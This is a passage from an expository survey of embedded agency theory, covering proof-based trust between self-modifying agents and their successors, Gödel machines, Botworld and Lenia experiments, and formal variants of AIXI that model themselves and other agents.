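$\mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})$ means that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, and $\psi(n)$ means that the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. A mechanical check decides $\psi(n)$ for any given $n$. If ZFC is consistent, the check succeeds for $n = 12$, so $T_{12}$ proves $\psi(12)$ and therefore proves that $T_{13}$ is consistent.

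The definition looks circular because each theory refers to the next. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that such definitions can be made rigorous.

To show that the theories are consistent, Fallenstein first supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Suppose 3 is the first number to encode a contradiction. Then $\psi(3)$ is false, so the extra axiom in $T_3$ adds nothing to PA. $T_2$ is PA plus the consistency of PA, $T_1$ adds one more consistency statement of this kind, and $T_0$ adds another. ZFC proves that all such theories are consistent. It therefore proves that if $T_0$ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

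If $T_0$ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC would be inconsistent. $T_0$ is therefore consistent if ZFC is. So are all the later theories, because if one of them were inconsistent, the theory before it would prove that the later theory is both consistent and inconsistent.

An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust that theory's proofs of any statement that a single checkable counterexample would refute. "The agent never destroys the world" is such a statement if the world is computable. If it were false, the successor's theory could verify the step at which the destruction happened, so the theory would be inconsistent if it also proved the statement. These theories also don't keep getting weaker, unlike those in the ladder. Fallenstein showed that, from some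 point on, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

"Somebody eventually presses the button" is a different kind of statement, because no finite period of waiting refutes it. To let the chain's limited trust cover expected utility, Fallenstein and Soares add up utility over time with discount weights. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utility is 1 at every step from the moment somebody presses the button, an agent that waits at the first step gets at most 1/2 in total. An agent that presses immediately already has 3/4 after two steps, which refutes the claim that waiting is as good as pressing. In general, if one discounted total is smaller than another, a finite calculation can show it, so the chain's limited trust covers comparisons between such totals.

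Fallenstein and Soares only outline how to extend their proof to this case. The extension requires discounting and a computable utility calculation, so it doesn't cover an agent with a universal prior, which is uncomputable.

Logicians have since worked out more precisely how far trust can extend along such chains, and *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reviews and extends their results. A computer can list an infinite chain in which each theory correctly trusts the next about statements of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$", such as "the agent answers every request sooner or later". But no computer can list one in which this trust extends to statements of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that for every $z$", such as "for every kind of error, there is a time after which the agent never makes it again". Even if each theory only has to prove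 the next one consistent, PA cannot prove of any infinite chain a computer can list that all its theories do so. Each agent in Fallenstein's chain can thus approve its immediate successor, but PA cannot prove that the approvals will continue forever.

### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also requires a proof before it rewrites itself. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, it is a suggester–verifier agent whose fallback action is to become another suggester–verifier agent with the same kind of fallback. Doing nothing counts as rewriting itself into an identical copy.

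If a Gödel machine considers a successor that checks proofs in the same theory, it needs step 3 and runs into the Löbian obstacle. It could accept successors with weaker theories, like the agent on the ladder, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

A Gödel machine must also prove that a rewrite is strictly better than its fallback. To make a rewrite worth 0.9, for example, it must prove that carrying on as it is would be worth less than 0.9. But if its theory were inconsistent, its future self might accept a proof of anything, and a lucky suggester might propose the best possible action, worth perhaps 0.95. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove that its theory is consistent. The same problem arises for every action it might prefer to its fallback, even one that leaves its theory unchanged. The machine may never rewrite itself, although if its axioms are true,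 any rewrite it does make won't lower its expected utility.

### Trust without proofs

Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) built on this in *Understanding Trust* and looked for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility does not want to modify itself. Their agents use updateless decision theory, so they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations.

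In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its actions for all possible observations at once. It gains nothing from self-modification because it could have chosen the resulting behaviour directly. The proof takes only a few lines, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and no version of the agent has to trust another.

Another version chooses a separate action for each observation, without knowing what it will choose after the others. This is closer to the situation of an agent with a cleverer successor, but the agent can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose it presses a red or a green button on two occasions, and remembers neither choice. It gets \$10 for green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is only 25% likely to press green on the other occasion, green is worth \$2.50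 and red \$3.75, so it presses red. It would then benefit from a modification that made it press green both times.

Demski and colleagues prove that this agent doesn't prefer to modify itself if such problems are absent and several other assumptions hold. One assumption is that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation. Another is that the agent estimates the value of its best later choice at least as highly as if it already knew that choice. They compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it is rather strong.

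The theorems also assume that the world is "fair", meaning that an agent's success depends on its behaviour and not on how its code produces it. Some such assumption is necessary because an environment could otherwise reward agents for modifying themselves. But Orseau and Ring's environments can read the agent's code and punish one particular program, so the theorems don't apply to embedded agents in general.

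Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. A realistic agent would also be uncertain about calculations it hasn't finished, including calculations about itself. They suggest starting from logical induction, a 2016 theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues about how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It is still a conjecture that a theorem about self-trust will follow.

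A more practical approach limits what the agent can change and tests each change statistically. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent that can modify only a small add-on and the software around a fixed base model. Each modification must pass a statistical gate, which issues a certificate that counts against a fixed error budget. The gate plays a role similar to that of the verifier, but it controls the risk of error instead of requiring a proof. Because the base model never changes, the gate can only select among behaviours that it already produces.

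## Simulated worlds that run their own agents

In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares released Botworld, a concrete world for illustrating the difficulties of embedded agents. Their employer, the research institute MIRI, announced it as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents. Botworld's rules compute everything in it, including the robots' thinking.

### Botworld

Botworld is a cellular automaton whose cells are much more complex than those of the Game of Life. Each square of its grid can hold items and robots. Each robot contains a small computer that stores its program and data in registers of limited size, and its processor's speed determines how many instructions it can execute per step. At each step a robot may, for example, move, pick up an item, inspect or destroy another robot in its square, or build a new robot from parts. Inspecting a robot reveals its program. Processors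 are items too, so a robot that finds a faster one can build a successor that executes more instructions per step. AIXI's formula can't account for the benefit of such a plan, because it assumes that the agent always finishes computing its action in time.

A game from the discussion that followed the release shows something else the standard model leaves out. The player's robot starts in the player's home square on the left. A robot on the right holds a valuable item, which the player wants in the home square at the end. The robot on the right waits until a visitor has stayed for two turns, inspects the visitor's code, and moves left only if that code is exactly the smallest program that never takes any action. As in the Simpleton Gambit, the player therefore needs a robot that moves right and then overwrites itself with the do-nothing program.

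Orseau and Ring's definition can select such a robot. If the robot runs a bounded version of AIXI, it can move right and then pass at every later step, as the do-nothing program would. But the registers still contain AIXI's code, so the other robot stays where it is.

It is fair to object that AIXI, as a learner, should get many rounds of practice, and that if one of its outputs triggers a real overwrite, it could learn to use that output. The failure depends on how the programmers connect AIXI's outputs to the registers, and practice doesn't help if no output reaches them. But even a well-connected AIXI would have to learn from experience that this output leads to reward. It couldn't work that out from a description of Botworld that includes its own code as an object, because its formula doesn't identify any object in the world as the thing doing the calculation.

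Botworld has been used more for illustration than for experiments. *Exploring Botworld*, a post that accompanied version 1.1, presents it as a tool for reasoning about different formal models of AI, with complex agents playing simple games inside it. Such agents are hard to write because the robots' built-in language is very basic. Soares and Fallenstein said that encoding Botworld's own laws in it is not trivial, and they suggested replacing it with an easier language for particular problems. A robot that proves things about its successors would need far more than an encoding of those laws.

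A later forum post, *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, compares Botworld with the Game of Life and Core War. It describes Botworld as useful but rather complex, and the Game of Life as very simple but too verbose for writing dilemmas by hand. In Core War, programs fight each other in a shared memory of, say, a megabyte, with one instruction per memory slot. Core War has no input or output, so its programs are fully embedded. However, a short loop can quickly overwrite a sizable part of the memory, and a program that stops to analyse its opponent may not survive long enough to use the analysis. The post suggests limiting how far programs can see, so that they would have to travel to learn about their world.

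### Patterns that hold themselves together

In Botworld, somebody has to write the robots' programs. Artificial life researchers study whether agents can form in a world that has no robots or registers. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues looked for such agents in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. Each cell in Lenia has a value between 0 and 1. At each step, a growth function converts a weighted average of the surrounding cells into an increase or decrease in the cell's value. Hamon and colleagues combined ten such rules, with 132 adjustable parameters in all.

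Obstacles added to the simulation destroy any matter that touches them. A moving pattern can detect an obstacle only by losing part of its own body. Moving is also precarious because the pattern has to grow new cells at the front while the cells at the back die. If growth gets slightly ahead, the pattern explodes across the grid, and if it falls behind, the pattern vanishes.

Their search optimises the rules and the starting pattern together:

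1. It starts with a collection of 40 random settings and records where the matter ends up under each.
2. It picks a target position, usually a little farther away than any position reached so far, and takes the stored setting that came closest to it.
3. It runs the world for 50 steps and compares the final grid with a disk at the target. It then adjusts the setting by gradient descent, making many small changes that each reduce the difference.
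4. It tests the new setting with 20 arrangements of obstacles, adds it to the collection, and returns to step 2.

The obstacles are all in one half of the grid, so early targets require only movement and later ones require movement through obstacles. After 120 rounds the collection has 160 settings. Ten repetitions gave 1,600 settings, of which 486 produced a pattern that stayed in one piece and kept moving. A harder test then put each of these patterns through 50 runs of 2,000 steps, with 24 obstacles, one of them directly in its path. In this test, 261 patterns survived more than 95% of their runs.

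Random search with the same computing budget tried 117,000 settings and found 30 moving patterns, 20 of which passed the harder test. The directed search found 16 times as many moving patterns, and its best ones were faster. A larger share of the random search's patterns passed the test (67% against 54%), though 30 is a small sample. The directed search's 486 patterns are also not independent discoveries, since each new setting starts from an old one. It may be more informative that nine of the ten repetitions produced at least one pattern that passed.

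Hamon and colleagues also tried conditions that were not part of the search. The ten best patterns almost always survived among 48 obstacles and coped with noise, irregularly timed cell updates, and large changes of scale. Fast-moving obstacles often killed them. When the experimenters cut away part of a pattern, it changed direction as it regrew. The damage to its shape is both the perception and the start of the response, because no part of the pattern is a brain.

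These patterns resemble Orseau and Ring's agent with a heart, which had to survive gliders. Hamon and colleagues' survival test serves as the utility function, and the random obstacles stand in for uncertainty about the environment. But Orseau and Ring take the laws of the world as given and look for the best initial pattern, while this search changes the laws as well. It therefore shows that some worlds support robust patterns, but not how to solve the programmer's problem of finding a good initial program for a world whose laws nobody can change.

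Lenia also allows matter to appear from nowhere. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that conserves mass, in which several species with different rules can share a grid and compete for the matter in it.

### An automaton inside a universal computer

According to the big world hypothesis, the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent can't learn a final solution and does better to keep adapting. Researchers usually model this by imposing a limit on the agent's memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues wanted the limit to follow instead from the agent being inside the world.

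A universal-local environment is universal because its rules can simulate any algorithm, and local because every cell changes by the same rule, using only a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life has both properties. The number of surrounding cells that affect a cell's future state grows with time, from 24 for its state two steps ahead to 440 for its state ten steps ahead.

An embedded agent is then an automaton occupying some of the cells. It has input cells $X$, output cells $Y$ and internal cells $\Theta$, with a function $u$ that updates the internal state and a function $\pi$ that produces the output. Write $b^k(\Theta)$ for the surrounding cells that can affect $\Theta$ within $k$ steps. The main equivalence holds if, for some $k$,

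$$b^k(\Theta)=X .$$

If every outside influence on the internal cells passes through the inputs, the automaton is equivalent to a policy with internal memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process. This is the standard model of an agent that sees only part of a changing world.

The result restores less of the dualist framework than it seems to. Suppose $\Theta$ is a ten-by-ten square in the Game of Life. The 44 cells around it are its inputs for one step, so a glider about to destroy the contents counts as an observation, and the destruction counts as an update of the internal state. The equivalence changes how death is described but doesn't prevent it. The laws of the world also determine the functions $u$ and $\pi$, so programmers can choose only the initial contents of the square, as in Orseau and Ring's definition.

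A finite set of cells has a finite number of states, which limits how it can behave. Ten two-valued cells, for example, have 1,024 possible states. If their input never changes, they must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat the same sequence. Lewandowski and colleagues add that an automaton can't sense or act on arbitrarily small parts of its world, and that the world may need several steps to compute one step of the automaton.

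### Interactivity

To measure how well such an agent keeps adapting, Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective they call interactivity. Let $b$ be the sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs, and let $K$ be Kolmogorov complexity. The agent's interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T := K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1}),$$

the number of bits that knowledge of the past saves in describing the future. Suppose an agent has constant inputs and is about to output 1,000 bits. The rough values are:

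| The next 1,000 outputs | Bits needed without the past | Bits needed given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| New coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| An exact repeat of 1,000 earlier coin tosses | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues propose, as what they call a speculative thesis, that the score measures the capability for continual adaptation. The last row is a reason for doubt, because a player piano with a long roll would score well even though it never learns.

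Their first theorem is that an agent's maximum interactivity grows with its capacity $C$ and, apart from constants, lies between $\alpha C$ and $C$ for some fraction $\alpha$. For the lower bound, they describe an automaton that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search through possible futures. For the upper bound, they argue that the automaton's behaviour can't be more complex than the automaton, because the automaton generates it. But the behaviour includes the inputs. If the world sends a stone 1,000 random bits and then the same bits again, the stone's interactivity is close to 1,000 however few internal states it has. The upper bound seems safe only when the agent produces its own inputs, as it does in the experiments.

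Interactivity is uncomputable, so an actual learner needs a substitute. Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent a predictor of its own future behaviour and replace complexity with squared prediction error. They run the predictor twice over the same stretch of behaviour, once with its parameters frozen and once while it continues to learn:

$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}_T\approx\sum_{k}\Big[\delta_{t+k}^2(\text{frozen})-\delta_{t+k}^2(\text{learning})\Big],$$

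where $\delta$ is the prediction error. If the squared errors add up to 9 for the frozen predictor and 4 for the learning one, the agent scores 5. It therefore looks for behaviour that it can't predict yet but can learn to predict.

A second theorem is that an agent with this objective does worse if it stops learning. If the predictor stops learning, the score is zero because the two errors are equal. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn to predict it. The theorem holds for this objective, but it doesn't show that every embedded agent should keep learning. In the two-bit world with a heart and a shield, the best initial program never changed, and its interactivity would be about zero.

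### Linear and nonlinear networks

The experiments have no outside world. A network receives its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and outputs its next action. A linear model predicts these actions. At each step, the network simulates ten steps ahead and changes its parameters to increase the estimated interactivity.

Deep networks with ReLU units, which are nonlinear and set negative values to zero, collapsed to low interactivity, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Deep linear networks maintained their interactivity. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor can follow for a short time and a learning one indefinitely. Wider linear networks did slightly better, and deeper ones did much better but oscillated more.

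The effect of depth is surprising because, with fixed parameters, a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer could, apart from the rescaling of the output. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that extra depth lets the network change its linear function faster.

Lewandowski and colleagues are careful about the comparison with ReLU networks. No network had more than four layers, but learning through ten simulated steps makes the calculation about 40 layers deep, and such calculations are unstable. This may explain part of the ReLU networks' failure. The networks also ran on ordinary hardware, outside any simulated world, and the researchers say they aren't proposing to program an agent inside the Game of Life. The experiments therefore test a learning objective that the embedded model suggested, not an agent computed by its own environment.

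### Which part of the computation is the agent?

Orseau and Ring left open whether an agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or its horizon function. The Lenia patterns are evidence against all three. Once a pattern has travelled its own length, it occupies none of its original cells. Many noisy versions of a starting pattern grew into the same moving form, which suggests that different initial programs can lead to the same kind of agent. One initial program can also lead to several agents, as when one large disk split into separate patterns. Those patterns would all share the same utility and horizon functions, so neither function could distinguish one from another.

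In Lewandowski and colleagues' model, the agent sits behind a boundary. This boundary condition specifies a region's inputs but doesn't identify which regions contain agents. In a local world, every finite region has a boundary through which all outside influences must pass, so even a patch of empty cells qualifies as an automaton. The model's automaton also occupies a fixed set of cells, which a travelling pattern soon leaves.

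In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed inferring agency from behaviour. They formalised Daniel Dennett's idea that one can explain a system either mechanically or by its beliefs and goals. A device is a system described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one described by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. They illustrated this with the paths of an object in a small grid world.

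Suppose an object moves right, goes around a wall and stops at a lamp. We can predict this path by treating the object as an agent with the goal "reach the lamp", or as a device with the rule "move right, follow any wall until it is clear, and stop after 12 squares". If both fit equally well, their relative probability depends only on the prior. With prior weights of $2^{-5}$ for the goal and $2^{-11}$ for the rule, the object is 64 times as likely to be an agent as a device. If somebody moves the lamp and the object turns towards it, the rule fails, and describing the object as a device takes a longer rule.

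This definition allows degrees of agency, and it explains why a planet seems less like an agent than a cat does. But it starts from a system with known inputs and outputs, so somebody must already have drawn a boundary around that system. It also ignores code, so two programs that differ only in an idle bit get the same result. The comparison depends on a prior, so two observers may disagree about the same object. The paper's subtitle calls the definition relative.

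*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that one can attribute agency to a system only relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that the observer could have made differently. One commitment is where to draw the system's boundary, and nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. Another is the choice of causal variables. For some systems, an observer using one plausible set of variables would identify an agent as the source of an action, while an observer using another would find no agent.

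The boundary of an agent in Botworld depends on how the agent is defined. If the agent is the whole robot, a new processor changes the agent. If it is only the program, the processor is part of the environment, and a copy of the program in another robot may be the same agent. In Lenia, an observer who describes the world cell by cell finds only averages and growth functions, while one who follows the pattern sees it turn away from obstacles. In the 2025 version of their study, Hamon and colleagues cite Abel and colleagues' argument and then commit to a frame in which an agent has to form its own body, keep itself distinct from its surroundings, and behave effectively in them.

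The frame-dependent view seems the better answer to Orseau and Ring's question, because it covers how the boundary is drawn, which *Agents and Devices* takes for granted. Some frames are still more useful than others. A frame that follows the moving pattern can predict where the matter will be in 2,000 steps with far less computation than one that tracks every cell. Once the boundary is drawn, *Agents and Devices* offers a way to measure that advantage.

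The choice of what counts as the agent matters if utility is 1 "while the agent survives". If the agent is the pattern in its original cells, a pattern that travels dies almost at once, so the best initial program is one that stays still. Travelling is harmless if the agent is the moving form. In some of Hamon and colleagues' runs, two patterns collided and a third appeared. If a copy counts as the same agent, the best initial program may be one that reproduces, even if the original pattern soon disintegrates.

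## Later formal models of embedded universal agents

Copies are also a problem for the standard model's equations, which allow each history only one continuation. Suppose somebody is about to copy a program to a second computer, where the copy will receive a reward of 1 per step while the original receives 0. The program's future is worth 0, 1 or 0.5 per step, depending on whether the value function follows the original, follows the copy or averages the two. Orseau (2014), in *The Multi-slot Framework*, proposed a formal model for multiple AIs that can be copied, and he used it in a companion paper to study teleportation.

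Most later work changes what the agent predicts and does not address copying. The models differ in what the agent has beliefs about, where its own computation appears, and how much researchers have proved about each model.

### An agent that learns what its own future is worth

In the same year, Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* proposed doing without infinite sets. According to current physics, the universe can hold at most $10^{120}$ bits, so Hibbard saw no need for Turing machines with infinite tapes. His agent considers only stochastic programs with finite memory. It uses the single program that best combines shortness with a good fit to the history, whereas AIXI would average over all of them.

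Hibbard wanted the agent to be able to judge an offer of more computing power. The standard formula would have to work out what the agent would do with the extra power, and the agent can't calculate that until it has the power. So his agent looks back instead of ahead. At step $t$ it works out, for each past action $a_i$, the value that followed:

$$ov_i=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}} .$$

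Here $\gamma$ is a constant discount per step, and the divisor scales the finite sum up to what an infinite sum would give. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a utility of 0.5 at every step, each past action gets the value 5. The agent rounds these values, adds them to its history as if it had observed them, and looks for the best program for the extended history. That program has to predict values as well as observations, so the agent can use it to predict which next action will have the highest value.

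The agent plans only its next action, so the definition assumes nothing about what the agent will later be like. If higher utility has followed each purchase of a processor, the program can learn this, even if the agent that benefits is running new code. Hibbard compares this to chess, where a program's rating is approximately related to its search depth, so one can predict an improved program's strength before it is built.

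Looking back makes the values of recent actions unreliable, because they rest on very little data. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 immediately and 0 from then on, so that its true value is 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent values it at 10 after one step, 5.3 after two and 1.5 after ten. The error shrinks over time, unless the action kills the agent first.

If the utility function also depends on the agent's model of the world, the definition becomes circular, because the model must predict values that depend on the model itself. Hibbard avoids this by calculating utility with a model from an earlier step. *Self-modeling and motivated value selection* lists other problems that the framework is meant to address, such as the conflict between learning new values and following the current ones. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard extended the framework to agents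 that might corrupt the source of their rewards.

Hibbard also thought that a finite universe removes the Löbian obstacle. If there are only finitely many possible environments, histories and programs, a theory of them can be consistent, complete and decidable, and the agent doesn't need Peano arithmetic. This is true in principle but helps an embedded agent very little. A world of $10^{120}$ bits has $2^{10^{120}}$ states, and an agent inside it can't check them one by one. It still needs short, general proofs about its successors, and Critch's version of Löb's theorem applies even to searches for proofs of limited length. Hibbard expected inaccurate models and limited memory and speed to be more serious problems.

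### One prediction for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI, also predicts its own behaviour. It has a mixture $\xi$ of environments, which it updates on its percepts, and a separate mixture $\zeta$ of policies, which it updates on its own actions. At each step it takes the action that would be best if all its later actions followed $\zeta$. Each choice slightly improves on $\zeta$, and as the agent updates $\zeta$ to reflect these improvements, it acts as if it were planning further ahead. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions, most importantly that $\zeta$ comes to predict the agent's real policy. The original work did not construct a set of policies for which this holds, but later work did.

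Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself and about its environment are independent. Wyeth and Hutter removed that separation in an agent they call joint AIXI. It uses one universal distribution $\xi_U$ for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and predicts the next percept with

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}\,a_t).$$

Joint AIXI gives a program more weight for predicting the agent's actions well, just as it does for predicting percepts. Suppose two programs remain, each with probability 1/2. Under the "kind" program, the agent presses the left button 90% of the time and the reward is always 1. Under the "harsh" program, it presses left 10% of the time and the reward is always 0. The buttons have no effect under either program, so AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 whichever one it presses. Joint AIXI treats pressing left as evidence for the kind program, so it expects 0.9 from pressing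 left and 0.1 from pressing right.

This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. *Universal AI as Imitation* treats updating on one's own actions as though they were evidence about which hypothesis is true as a characteristic error. That criticism seems right in the example, since pressing left does not make the world kind. It is less clearly right when the world contains other agents that reason in the same way.

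Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that gives a program credit only for the percepts it predicts. With this mixture the agent is again indifferent between the two buttons. Up to a constant factor, the mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as the mixtures of AIXI and joint AIXI do.

### What joint AIXI can fail to learn

Many people assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on perhaps the simplest environment that responds to an agent, in which the action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this rule. Infinitely often, the probability it gives to the correct reward is below 1 by at least some fixed amount. If that probability is 0.9 each time, the probability of the whole sequence of rewards falls to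 about 0.5% after 50 such steps and eventually approaches zero.

AIXI can't fail in this way. Its mixture contains the rule "the reward equals the action" with a fixed weight, for example $2^{-10}$. The probability it gives to the true rewards therefore never falls below 1/1,024, so AIXI can't keep mispredicting them forever. Joint AIXI's mixture has no such lower bound, because a program that contains the rule must also predict the actions, and the program loses weight if they are hard to predict.

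Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities so that they sum to 1 at every step removes the failure, at least in deterministic environments. (They can sum to less because some programs halt.) Wyeth and Hutter proved that the rescaled version learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction continues. Since rescaling is enough, the probability missing from the correct reward in the original version must belong to the possibility that no reward arrives, not to a wrong reward. Martin and colleagues interpret missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, so under their interpretation joint AIXI learns the rule but continues to expect that it might die.

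The negative result is a worst-case one, since the troublesome sequence of actions is uncomputable and no one knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. The agent's own behaviour is harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so it has no useful guarantees about that behaviour, and Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them. They think the rescaled version is unlikely to also learn noisy environments, but this is an open problem. Their theorems are all about prediction. Joint AIXI still has a reliable history and plans as if it will choose all its later actions, so the theorems don't cover an environment that rewrites the agent's code.

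### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses joint prediction as well, but makes sure that the agent's own behaviour is among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" $\lambda$, a probability distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts. A universe covers the agent, what it learns, and its surroundings, which may include other agents that are trying to predict it. The agent's prediction is a weighted mixture,

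$$\rho(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t),$$

and it updates the weights on both its actions and its percepts. The probabilities that $\rho$ gives to the next action are the agent's self-model, and those it gives to the next percept are its environment model.

There are two ways to choose actions with such a mixture. The "embedded best response" ignores the self-model and looks for the policy that would do best in the environment model if the agent always followed it. This requires every history to have a positive probability under $\rho$, since otherwise some predictions would be undefined. The $k$-step planner looks only $k$ steps ahead and relies on the self-model after that. With $k=1$ it takes the action $a$ that maximises

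$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho(e\mid ha)}\big[(1-\gamma)\,r(e)+\gamma\,V_\rho(hae)\big],$$

where $V_\rho$ is the value the agent expects if $\rho$ correctly describes its later actions as well as its percepts. Once the self-model has learned to predict $k$-step planning, another $k$ steps of planning on top of it reach $2k$ steps ahead, and so on. Under further assumptions, the planner converges to planning with no horizon at all.

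The two agents can disagree about a threat to their code. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 20 and a risky one that earns 1 immediately but has a 10% chance of turning the agent into a simpleton. The modifiable agent of 2011 valued the risky action at 19, and so does the one-step planner if its self-model includes that chance. But the embedded best response plans to keep acting cleverly, and it counts each clever action in the plan as evidence that no simpleton has replaced it, so it values the risky action at almost 21 and takes it. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this agent is still "ignorant" about changes to its own policy, even though its hypotheses include the agent itself.

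The main theorem about prediction assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture gives the true universe a positive weight, though a slightly weaker condition is enough. The agent's predictions of the entire future, including its own actions, then converge to the true probabilities. In the standard model one can take the true environment as given, but here the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior. Changing the prior therefore also changes the universe that the prior has to include.

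### How an agent can predict its predictor

The grain of truth is hard to obtain with two agents. Suppose each agent has a list of policies that the other might follow, and plans its best response. Agent 1's best response may not be on agent 2's list. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from agent 1's list. The grain of truth requires a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason about that set.

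AIXI's set of possible environments leaves out worlds that contain a second AIXI. One solution is a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the probabilities of programs' outputs, including those of programs that consult the oracle. A program could try to make the oracle wrong by asking whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow either answer.

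Reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers developed in 2015, gives both the agent and its candidate environments access to a reflective oracle, so an environment can contain another agent of the same kind. At least one reflective oracle is computable in the limit, so a program with access to random numbers could output better and better guesses at what reflective AIXI would do. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency. They say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement.

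*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the oracle construction from environments to universes, in a framework called MUPI. It also introduces an alternative to the oracle, the reflective universal inductor, and proves that one exists. This inductor is a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can consult. With either the oracle or the inductor, the agents satisfy the grain of truth condition, so they can predict one another consistently even though each also predicts the others' predictions.

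As in the standard model, the agent's thinking takes no time. A universe assigns a probability to each of the agent's actions but not to the time taken to choose it. The agent also has no location in the universe, unlike the automaton of Lewandowski and colleagues, which occupies particular cells. The convergence theorem assumes that the agent's policy produces all its actions, which is false once something has overwritten the agent's code.

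### Cooperation between similar agents

The paper proves that an agent behaves exactly like the corresponding standard agent if its beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment. Including the agent in its own hypotheses makes a difference only if those beliefs are linked, and the most important reason they might be linked is the presence of other agents.

The paper's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once against a copy of oneself. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Defecting pays 1 more whatever the other player does, so a standard agent defects. Now suppose an agent isn't sure how similar the players are, and spreads its prior over four universes:

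| Universe | Linked prior | Independent prior |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Expected payoff if the agent cooperates | 1.6 | 1 |
| Expected payoff if the agent defects | 1.4 | 2 |

Under the linked prior, cooperating makes it 80% likely that the other player cooperates too, so the agent cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever it thinks the two choices are more than 75% likely to match.

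To measure such links, the paper compares the weight of a universe with the product of the weights of its two halves, the agent's policy $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$:

$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)} .$$

In the example, $S$ is 0.68 bits in universes where the players match and −1.32 bits in universes where they differ. Its average, 0.28 bits, is how much information the agent's policy carries about the other player. On average under the prior, an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one that treats the two halves as independent.

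A universal prior always links agents to one another, because a program that describes a subroutine once and uses it for two agents is shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents. If the shared subroutine takes 1,000 bits, the saving is close to 1,000 bits, and the universe with similar agents gets far more weight. So an agent that prefers simple universes will reason about its similarity to others even if nobody designs it to, though how strongly it does so depends on the prior.

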